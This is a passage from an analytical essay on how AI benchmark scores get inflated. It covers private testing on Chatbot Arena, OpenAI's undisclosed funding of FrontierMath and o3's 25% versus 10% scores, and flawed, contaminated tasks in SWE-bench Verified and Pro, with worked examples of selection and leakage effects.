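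Private testing also gives developers data. A developer that serves its model through its own connection to the Arena sees every question visitors ask that model, so testing more versions collects more questions. Cohere received 5.9% of the questions with one version and 19.4% with three. The site also showed some developers' models far more often than others'. Individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's took part in at most 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but without fully open code and data together received 29.7%.

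Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the more open ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions visitors asked while it was active, but the mix of questions changes over time. Questions in Russian, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed how the others ranked.

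To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the Arena and keeping everything else the same. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data made the model better at Arena questions without making it more knowledgeable. The operators object that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, which is a good reason not to treat the doubling as a forecast of Arena ratings. But Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings, so some of the gain probably carries over.

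### The dispute over the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best rating. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary of the results, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. These figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, since testing more versions should give a larger gain.

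They also tested this on Chatbot Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

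LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on the spread the researchers chose for their imaginary versions, and that nothing on the Arena determined that spread. LMArena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It considered the difference between the two Aya-Vision-8B ratings to be within the normal margin of error.

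They also denied favouring some developers. They wrote that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that they had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models in 2025, more than they had for OpenAI or xAI. They said the site showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. They added that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that they had only ever published results for models available to the public. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick, which had held second place a few weeks earlier.

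LMArena and the researchers nearly agree on the share of open models on the leaderboard. LMArena puts it at 40.9% and accuses the researchers of understating it as 8.8%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open models. The researchers' total is 38.6% when it includes models that can be downloaded but aren't fully open.

### What the best of *N* ratings is worth

The size of the gain from choosing the best result can be worked out without a simulation. Suppose a developer submits *N* equally good versions. Each has the true rating θ, and its measured rating is θ + *sz*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the error and *z* is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The best measured rating is then θ plus *s* times the largest of *N* draws. All *N* draws fall below a value *x* with probability Φ(*x*)*ᴺ*, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single draw does. The average of the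 largest draw, *c*, follows from this:

*c* = ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)*ᴺ*⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral runs over all values of *x*. For two versions *c* is 0.56, for 10 it is 1.54, for 27 it is 2.0 and for 50 it is 2.25. It grows slowly because each additional version has to beat a record that is already high.

With *s* = 10 rating points, the highest-rated of 10 equally good versions will on average be rated 15.4 points too high, and the highest-rated of 27 will be rated 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of battles, which a visitor would hardly notice, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B were rated 17 points apart.

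An error of ten points is realistic. If a model faces equally strong opponents and there are no ties, *s* is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each should therefore be rated about 14 points too high, close to the operators' estimate of 11. The error margins on the two Aya-Vision-8B ratings also suggest an *s* of about 11 if they are the usual 95% intervals. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. The operators are right that the gap is noise, but a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy ratings still gains about 6 points on average.

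By the same arithmetic, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of 65 points. Errors that large would be normal after about 30 votes, far fewer than the Arena collects, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

Versions usually differ in their true ratings. If those ratings vary around an average with standard deviation *t*, the best measured rating exceeds that average by *c*√(*s*² + *t*²). A share *t*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of this excess comes from true differences between versions, and the rest is luck. The table shows the result in rating points for *s* = 10.

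| Versions tested | Real spread *t* | Best rating minus true average | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 6.9 |
| 27 | 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 27 | 10 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 27 | 20 | 44.7 | 35.8 | 8.9 |

When the versions differ more, the developer gains more by choosing the best one, and a smaller share of that gain is error. This supports the operators' argument that private testing helps developers find their best model. New votes also remove the error, because nobody used them to select the model. If the site pools old and new votes, the error halves once there are as many new votes as old ones.

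The real improvement that remains is in pleasing Arena visitors. A developer that picks the version with the most emoticons may find that customers with other needs like it less. New votes for the experimental Maverick could not have corrected the misleading impression it gave, because buyers were getting a different model. Luck in choosing among 27 versions might explain a fall of a few places, but probably not one from second to 32nd.

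### New rules for unreleased models

In their reply, the operators promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, they would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy LMArena (2025) published in September applies to any model that developers first tested anonymously, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes.

By 30 April 2026 the site also had a rule that addresses the Maverick problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a rating listed just before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, the operators remove the model from the leaderboard until they can retest it. For models that are already public, the operators complete the tests and publish the scores, whatever they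 are.

The operators also changed how often models appear in battles. In September 2025, public models with higher ratings were more likely to appear. The later policy makes the chances roughly equal, with exceptions for the sake of the visitors' experience and the integrity of the ranking.

*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a more recent version of Arena's policy, still allows developers to test many unreleased versions at once, receive the ratings privately and withdraw any version they like. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every rating permanently, as Bolton and colleagues proposed for bonds, and to limit how many private versions each developer can test at a time, to three for example. Without full publication, readers can't tell whether a high rating is the only result or the best of 27.

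### From university project to company

The Arena began as a research project, and its founders turned it into a company in 2025. Contrary Research puts the company's seed round at $100 million. Investors who put in that much expect the company to find paying customers. The AI developers that the Arena ranks are obvious candidates, because they want to know how people will react to a model before they release it.

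The Arena's position is close to that of a rating agency that depends on issuers. A developer that dislikes the rules can take its unreleased models elsewhere, which would make the site less attractive to visitors. Under its policy, the Arena also gives developers the conversations from private tests to help them improve their models. This is more useful to a developer with many versions to test. The operators could favour large developers without altering any votes, just by leaving private testing unlimited.

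Venture capital may not explain what happened in 2025. The organisers were already allowing some developers to test several versions in November 2024, before the company existed, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems grew gradually out of concessions to large developers. The rule on identical models came after the company had raised its money. Like the rating agencies, the company has a great deal to lose if people stop trusting its rankings. It also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, which is how outsiders were able to check it.

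### What one episode can show

Competition gave Meta a reason to make Maverick look good. According to The Verge, the company had postponed Llama 4 several times because the model fell short of the company's expectations, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just attracted wide attention with a rival open model. A high Arena ranking was a quick way to look competitive. But other developers faced the same competition, and the study does not show that any of them advertised a version they then failed to release.

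The case provides little evidence about the effects of booms and downturns. The Arena opened in May 2023 and has operated mostly during an investment boom. The count of private versions covers only three months of that boom, so Meta's 27 can't be compared with a count from a downturn. The episode also fits the rival prediction that a developer exaggerates when it is in trouble, because Meta's model was behind in April 2025 even though the company had plenty of money.

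A downturn could reduce this bias if developers had less money to build and test extra versions. If a developer cut its private tests from 27 to 10, and the versions were equally good, the average exaggeration would fall from 20 points to 15.4. That 4.6-point difference is less than half the error in a single rating, so researchers would need many releases from both booms and downturns to detect it. They would also have to account for the new rules, introduced during the boom, that changed how the Arena treats early ratings.

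## FrontierMath and o3: a developer that pays for the test

OpenAI paid for the questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and owned them. This gave it more influence over the test than Meta had when it picked a flattering version of its model for a test that other people owned. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The public learned of OpenAI's support for the benchmark on the same day. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, tested the version of o3 that customers could use and found that it solved about 10%.

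### What OpenAI paid for

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems by more than 60 mathematicians, according to The Decoder. The problems were new and unpublished, so a model could not have picked up the answers from the internet. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model can write and run Python code, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. There is no partial credit. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Epoch added Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics, in 2025.

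Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of the deal. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and can see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the result, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test on unreleased models as often as it liked, while its rivals had to rely on Epoch to test theirs.

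Epoch had approached several possible funders before it agreed to this arrangement, which fits Esposito and Zhang's argument that good benchmarks attract too little outside money. One reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion that October.

### Late disclosure and a verbal promise

Before the November launch, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name it, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement, and Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement,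 although Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on the forum that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch kept a hold-out set OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch later said that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and that the hold-out set was still unfinished.

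OpenAI denied having used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. The denial came from "Nat from OpenAI", according to bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers more than the verbal promise, which was only about training. A developer that has the problems can also test dozens of unfinished models on them and keep whichever methods score best, without training on the answers. Several readers wanted the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it.

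Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the 25% score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, though he stressed that Epoch had not yet verified it. The economist Paul Romer disagreed about the incentive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that a scientist caught lying loses a career, but a technology company may need its lie to last only until it has an unbeatable lead. In the terms of the credit-rating models, he thinks the winner loses very little by being exposed. His argument requires a market in which one firm can gain a lasting lead, but an Anthropic model overtook OpenAI's on FrontierMath in June 2026, which is some evidence against that. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch published its own, unflattering score three months later.

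### Why 25% became 10%

Epoch released its o3 result on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the model did worse than OpenAI had initially implied. The gap was about 15 percentage points. Comparable pairs of scores exist for two other OpenAI models.

| Model | Problems | OpenAI's score | Epoch's score | Reporting gap |
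|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Tiers 1–3 | 32% | 11% | 21 |
| o3 | Tiers 1–3 | 25.2% | about 10% | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | Tier 4 | 14.6% | 17% | −2 |

The best-supported explanation for the o3 gap is a difference in model versions, which OpenAI confirmed. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and practical use after the December demonstration. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, also found that the public o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before release.

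OpenAI probably used more computing as well. ARC Prize said that every computing level of the released o3 was smaller than the version it had tested. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists extra computing and a better harness only as possible causes, since Epoch had no part in OpenAI's run. Both are more plausible given the o3-mini result in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, which compares scores for that model at the same reasoning setting and shows an even larger gap. Some of Epoch's early scores may also have been too low. In November 2025 it raised its limit on text per problem tenfold because more and more models were reaching it.

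The problem set had changed too, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. On OpenAI's set, 25% is 45 correct answers. If Epoch's set contained all of the original problems, the same 45 answers would give 15.5% even if o3 had failed every new one.

There is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but one feature of its o3-mini scores is odd. OpenAI reported almost the same success rate on the hardest of the three tiers (28%) as on the whole set, whereas Epoch, using a lower reasoning setting, found that the model did much better on the easiest tier than on the harder ones. OpenAI's result could come from a stronger harness that helped most with difficult problems, or from the model's familiarity with those problems.

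The score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 at release differs from Epoch's by one problem out of 48. Epoch's score of 17% comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, which appeared after Epoch had found a mistake in its own grading and credited the model with one more correct answer. If OpenAI ran this test itself, the exaggeration in its scores had disappeared while the investment boom was still going on.

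### Separating access from ability

A hold-out set contains problems that the funder cannot see. Prior access helps only on the other problems, so a model whose score depends on access should do worse on the hold-out set. But the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves 40% of the visible problems and 25% of the hidden ones, while a model from a company without access solves 30% and 25%. About 5 points of the first model's 15-point gap then come from the visible problems being easier, and the other 10 come from access.

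Epoch's original plan was weaker than this, because OpenAI would receive the questions in the 50-problem set but not the solutions. Romer objected that OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve them. His objection still applies to Tiers 1 to 3. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private questions in these tiers and the solutions to 237, which leaves 53 with hidden solutions. Epoch protected Tier 4 better by withholding both the questions and the solutions for 20 of its 48 private problems.

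| Model | Test | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points lower on the held-out problems than on the rest, as would be expected if access gave its developer an advantage. But there are so few held-out problems that the difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to 25 points, so this comparison could easily miss a large advantage.

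On Tier 4, the OpenAI models did much better on the held-out problems, which the company had never seen. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them held-out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there is no evidence of over-fitting, which would make a model unusually good at the visible problems. That is fair, but the 20 held-out problems may be easier, which would hide a modest advantage on the visible ones. Separate scores for a rival's model on each group would help to settle whether they are.

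All these results are for later models. Epoch does not appear to have published a hold-out score for o3, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether access to the problems helped o3 in December 2024. A developer can also collect the hold-out questions during the test, and then they are no longer hidden. Epoch ran a DeepSeek model on another company's servers to protect the data, but it tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems on OpenAI's ChatGPT website.

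### Errors in the test and near-complete scores in 2026

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records that in May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After checking by hand, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of them. It corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

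An error in the answer key usually makes a good model look worse, because the grader rejects a correct solution. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the combined score of the models of the time would stay below 70%, even counting every problem that any of them had ever solved. Flaws in the test probably explain part of that limit. Wrong answers in a key can also help detect contamination, since a model that reproduces one may well have seen it before. But OpenAI itself ran the December test on o3, so outsiders would need its records to check for this.

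Scores on the corrected problems were soon very high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, both on Epoch's standard harness, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic had not funded the benchmark and lacked OpenAI's access to the problems, so a model did not need that access to score well. In September OpenAI announced 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The model then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

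*The Benchmark Trap* treats the deal between OpenAI and Epoch as invalidating "the very idea of AI evaluation". The terms were bad. OpenAI announced an unverified score of 25% for a model that customers never received, on a test it had secretly paid for. But anyone who dismissed that score as fiction would have badly underestimated later models. About a year after the announcement, Epoch measured 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although a more generous text limit makes the comparison with o3 imperfect.

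A year is a long time in this market, however. A customer who chose o3 in April 2025 because of the December score got a model that solved fewer than half as many problems as that score suggested. Fast progress may also protect a developer that exaggerates, because an inflated score looks less outrageous once a later model achieves it. If progress is fastest when money is plentiful, exaggeration would damage a developer's reputation least in a boom. This is a guess, and FrontierMath's history is too short to test it.

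A benchmark can avoid the access problem by asking questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. There are no existing solutions for a sponsor to see, and every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem, which removes another cause of the o3 gap. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The conjectures are public, so developers can still practise on them, but no developer has a head start.

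### Test owners that sell data to developers

Some evaluators have closer commercial ties to developers than Epoch had. Scale AI sells training data to companies that build language models and also ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards, using private questions and paid experts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) notes that Scale's customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it evaluates. Private questions are harder to leak, but readers cannot check whether they happen to suit a customer's model.

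Bansal and Maini also describe a bias that can arise without dishonesty. If the same experts write a customer's training examples and later judge its model, they may prefer answers that resemble their own. The researchers simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of two imaginary data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' responses to 805 new questions.

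GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 50.7% of comparisons, while Claude preferred that copy in only 39.1%. On a rating scale like Chatbot Arena's, GPT-4o's copy was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude did. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes. The experiment shows that the judges disagreed in the expected direction, but not how much each contributed to the disagreement. The simulation also used a single model for all of each company's writing and judging, whereas a real company employs many people with different tastes. Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in the SEAL rankings of the time.

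They suggest that evaluators disclose their methods and publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their business ties to developers. They also suggest that companies separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests, as financial firms do. Epoch already does something similar for individual tests. It reports that xAI paid it and supplied computing credits for an evaluation of Grok 4, that it signed no confidentiality agreement, and that it publishes results whatever they are. Epoch published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4, which was partly due to connection failures.

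In the simulation, separating departments would not remove the bias if both hired the same experts, so each would need its own. A financial statement would disclose a conflict, but readers still wouldn't know how many points to subtract from a score. Epoch's FrontierMath pages now mention OpenAI's funding, for example, but that doesn't help readers decide how much of o3's 25% to believe. The evaluator must also be free to make such a statement, and Epoch's 2024 contract would have barred it from naming OpenAI until OpenAI agreed.

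## SWE-bench: a coding test whose scores rose as its validity fell

SWE-bench tests how well AI models fix software. Its tasks come from a public website, so any developer's training data may contain the answers, whereas OpenAI was the only developer with access to most of FrontierMath's problems. The best published SWE-bench score rose from 2% in October 2023 to 81% in February 2026. That month, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting results on the version it had helped to create. It recommended a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation about five months later.

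### From a bug report to a task

Many programmers keep and discuss their software on the website GitHub. Users report faults there in posts called issues. Someone then proposes a change to the code, often with tests, which are small programs that check whether the software works correctly. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 such proposals from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python. It kept accepted proposals that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

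The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. It does not see the tests, some of which check that the fault is gone and others that the patch has not broken anything that worked before. The model solves a task only if its patch passes every test, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. The average issue is 195 words long. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the original programmer changed about 33 of them.

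This makes grading quick and consistent. But the original programmers wrote their tests to check their own fix for a bug, and there are usually other correct ways to fix it.

### How the task set changed

By August 2024 the best system solved 20% of the tasks, and OpenAI suspected that faulty tasks were holding the scores down. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers saw a serious problem. The reviewers flagged unclear descriptions in 38.3% of tasks and tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. One test required a warning with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the reviewed tasks and worked with the benchmark's creators to release 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

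The table shows that changing the tasks alone doubled the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The later Verified figures come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), except the last, which comes from a page of personal notes, *SWE Bench*, and is less certain.

| Date | Task set | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full set (2,294 tasks) | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
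| August 2024 | Full set | Best on the leaderboard | 20% |
| August 2024 | Lite (300 easier tasks) | Best on the leaderboard | 43% |
| August 2024 | Full set | GPT-4o | 16% |
| August 2024 | Verified (500 tasks) | GPT-4o, same harness | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | Verified | Best published | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best published | 80.9% |
| Mid-2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | About 94% |

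Verified contains fewer long tasks than the full set, so some of GPT-4o's gain may come from easier tasks. But OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if it had removed impossible ones, so the old score was probably too low. Still, a single trend line from 1.96% to 80.9% combines the models' progress with the effects of changed tasks and better harnesses.

Developers did not always run all 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, typically because the rest would not run reliably. This seems to matter little, since one model's score changed by 0.1 points when Epoch left out 16 such tasks.

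### The audit of 138 tasks

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limits or flaws in the test. It audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, had serious flaws.

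In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One issue was a request for a tool to read a certain kind of note in Python code. The tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task description did not mention. For example, a programmer had fixed three faults together in a mathematics package, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. A further 5.1% had other problems.

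The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported that at least 59.4% of "the benchmark's tasks" were flawed. That figure applies only to the 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 did not solve consistently. OpenAI deliberately audited these because flaws were most likely there, as models often fail a task because its test is faulty. The 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Any flaws in those are likely to be of another kind, such as tests that check too little.

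Brand and Denain (2025) gave a lower estimate in an earlier review for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. They had chosen very hard tasks and applied a strict standard to get an upper bound, so one would expect the share they judged invalid to be at least as high as OpenAI's. Both reviews found that flaws are common among the hardest tasks, but the reviewers evidently disagreed about what counts as a flaw.

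### Answers in the training data

In 2023 there was little sign of contamination. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models, though not GPT-4, scored similarly on tasks from before and after the start of that year. Still, OpenAI warned when it released SWE-bench Verified that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the material. Brand and Denain note that half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django.

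OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One set of tests required an option called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included both the option and the version of Django that introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and could vary its prompts over 15 turns. In the strongest cases, another model checked that those prompts had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix after a short hint. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini reproduced details of both the issue and the fix from only a task's ID.

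These examples show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points each model gained as a result, because OpenAI published neither the share of tasks affected nor scores with those tasks removed. The high scores of 2026 allow a rough check. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without a leaked answer, a model that had seen no leaked answers could score at most 83.6%. A score of 94% would mean that Claude Mythos Preview passed at least 52 of the flawed tasks. It may have memorised the fixes, or used the rest of the project's code to guess what the tests required.

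A model can also find the answer during the test, online or in the project's stored history. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, closed these routes and reran a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than 1 point below its usual result, but the newer Opus 4.8 scored 9.1 points below its own. Cursor benefits from doubts about public benchmarks because it promotes a private one, but it also reported a drop of 7.5 points for its own model.

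### The replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026. It has longer and more realistic tasks, and OpenAI had found less contamination in it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

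This time OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Those are 27.4% and 34.1% of all the tasks, so the shares here apply to the whole benchmark, apart from any flaws the filter missed. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%.

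Some of these flaws make a task easier to pass. For 9.4% of tasks in the public set, the flaw the engineers cited most often was tests that checked too little, which an incomplete patch can pass. This helps explain how a model can score 80.3%. That score means passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered at most 482 sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could account for about 69 of these, and the model most likely memorised or correctly guessed the answers to the rest.

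The developers knew of the risk of memorisation while they were still advertising the scores. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a footnote about it to its SWE-bench Pro result for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that Anthropic did much the same for Claude Opus 4.7.

### When the errors cancel

Contamination raises scores, and tests that reject correct solutions lower them. Suppose a model can fix the bugs in 60 of 100 tasks. Eighty tasks have sound tests, and the other 20 have tests that require an unstated detail, such as the name of a function. The model is equally good at both groups, so it writes 48 correct patches for the first group and 12 for the second. The flawed tests reject all 12, so the model scores 48% instead of 60%.

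Now suppose that the training data included the original fixes for 25 tasks, 20 sound and five flawed, and that the model reproduces them. It would have solved 12 of the 20 sound tasks anyway, so the leak adds eight. It also passes the five flawed tasks, because the original fixes contain the unstated detail. Its score is now 48 + 8 + 5 = 61%, which is almost right only because the 13 points added by the leak nearly offset the points lost to flawed tasks.

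| Leaked fixes | Sound tasks passed (of 80) | Flawed tasks passed (of 20) | Score on all 100 | Score on sound tasks only | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 0 | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| 25 | 56 | 5 | 61% | 70% | 60% |
| 50 | 64 | 10 | 74% | 80% | 60% |

Removing the flawed tasks corrects the score only if no fixes have leaked. If 25 have leaked, removing the flawed tasks raises a nearly accurate score of 61% to 70%. Leaks also distort comparisons between developers, since two equally able models score 48% and 61% if only one was exposed to the leaked fixes.

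The rows could also describe one benchmark as it ages, with the score rising by 26 points while the model's ability stays the same. SWE-bench has aged mostly during an investment boom, so such a rise could easily be mistaken for a bias caused by the investment cycle. Competition may have sped up the leaks by pushing developers to train on more public code, but scores from a single boom aren't enough to measure that effect.

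### OpenAI's interest in the result

Customers and investors used SWE-bench Verified to compare OpenAI with its rivals, so OpenAI had a stake in whether people kept trusting the benchmark. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. Retiring it removed a comparison in which OpenAI was usually behind. The Decoder suggested another possible motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially those with open models, look better than they are.

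There is good reason to think OpenAI acted in good faith, however. It published evidence against its own model and later withdrew its advice, which was embarrassing. It also used SWE-bench in its safety framework to judge whether a model could act dangerously on its own, so the 2024 repairs made OpenAI's models look more dangerous as well as more capable. Other organisations have lost confidence in Verified too. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed", and the testing company Vals AI lists it as an archived benchmark.

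OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 had failed, so even an honest audit was bound to find mostly errors that made models look worse. METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, looked at patches that had passed. It asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI patches, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had actually adopted, so METR adjusted its results for their strictness. It found that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not be good enough to adopt. The models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests.

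The AI models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would, so METR does not treat this result as evidence of a limit on their ability. But a customer who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model will fix 60% of their bugs expects too much.

METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of 27 tasks, far fewer than OpenAI's audit might suggest. But the sample is small and covers only three projects, and a maintainer may reject a working patch because the code is untidy.

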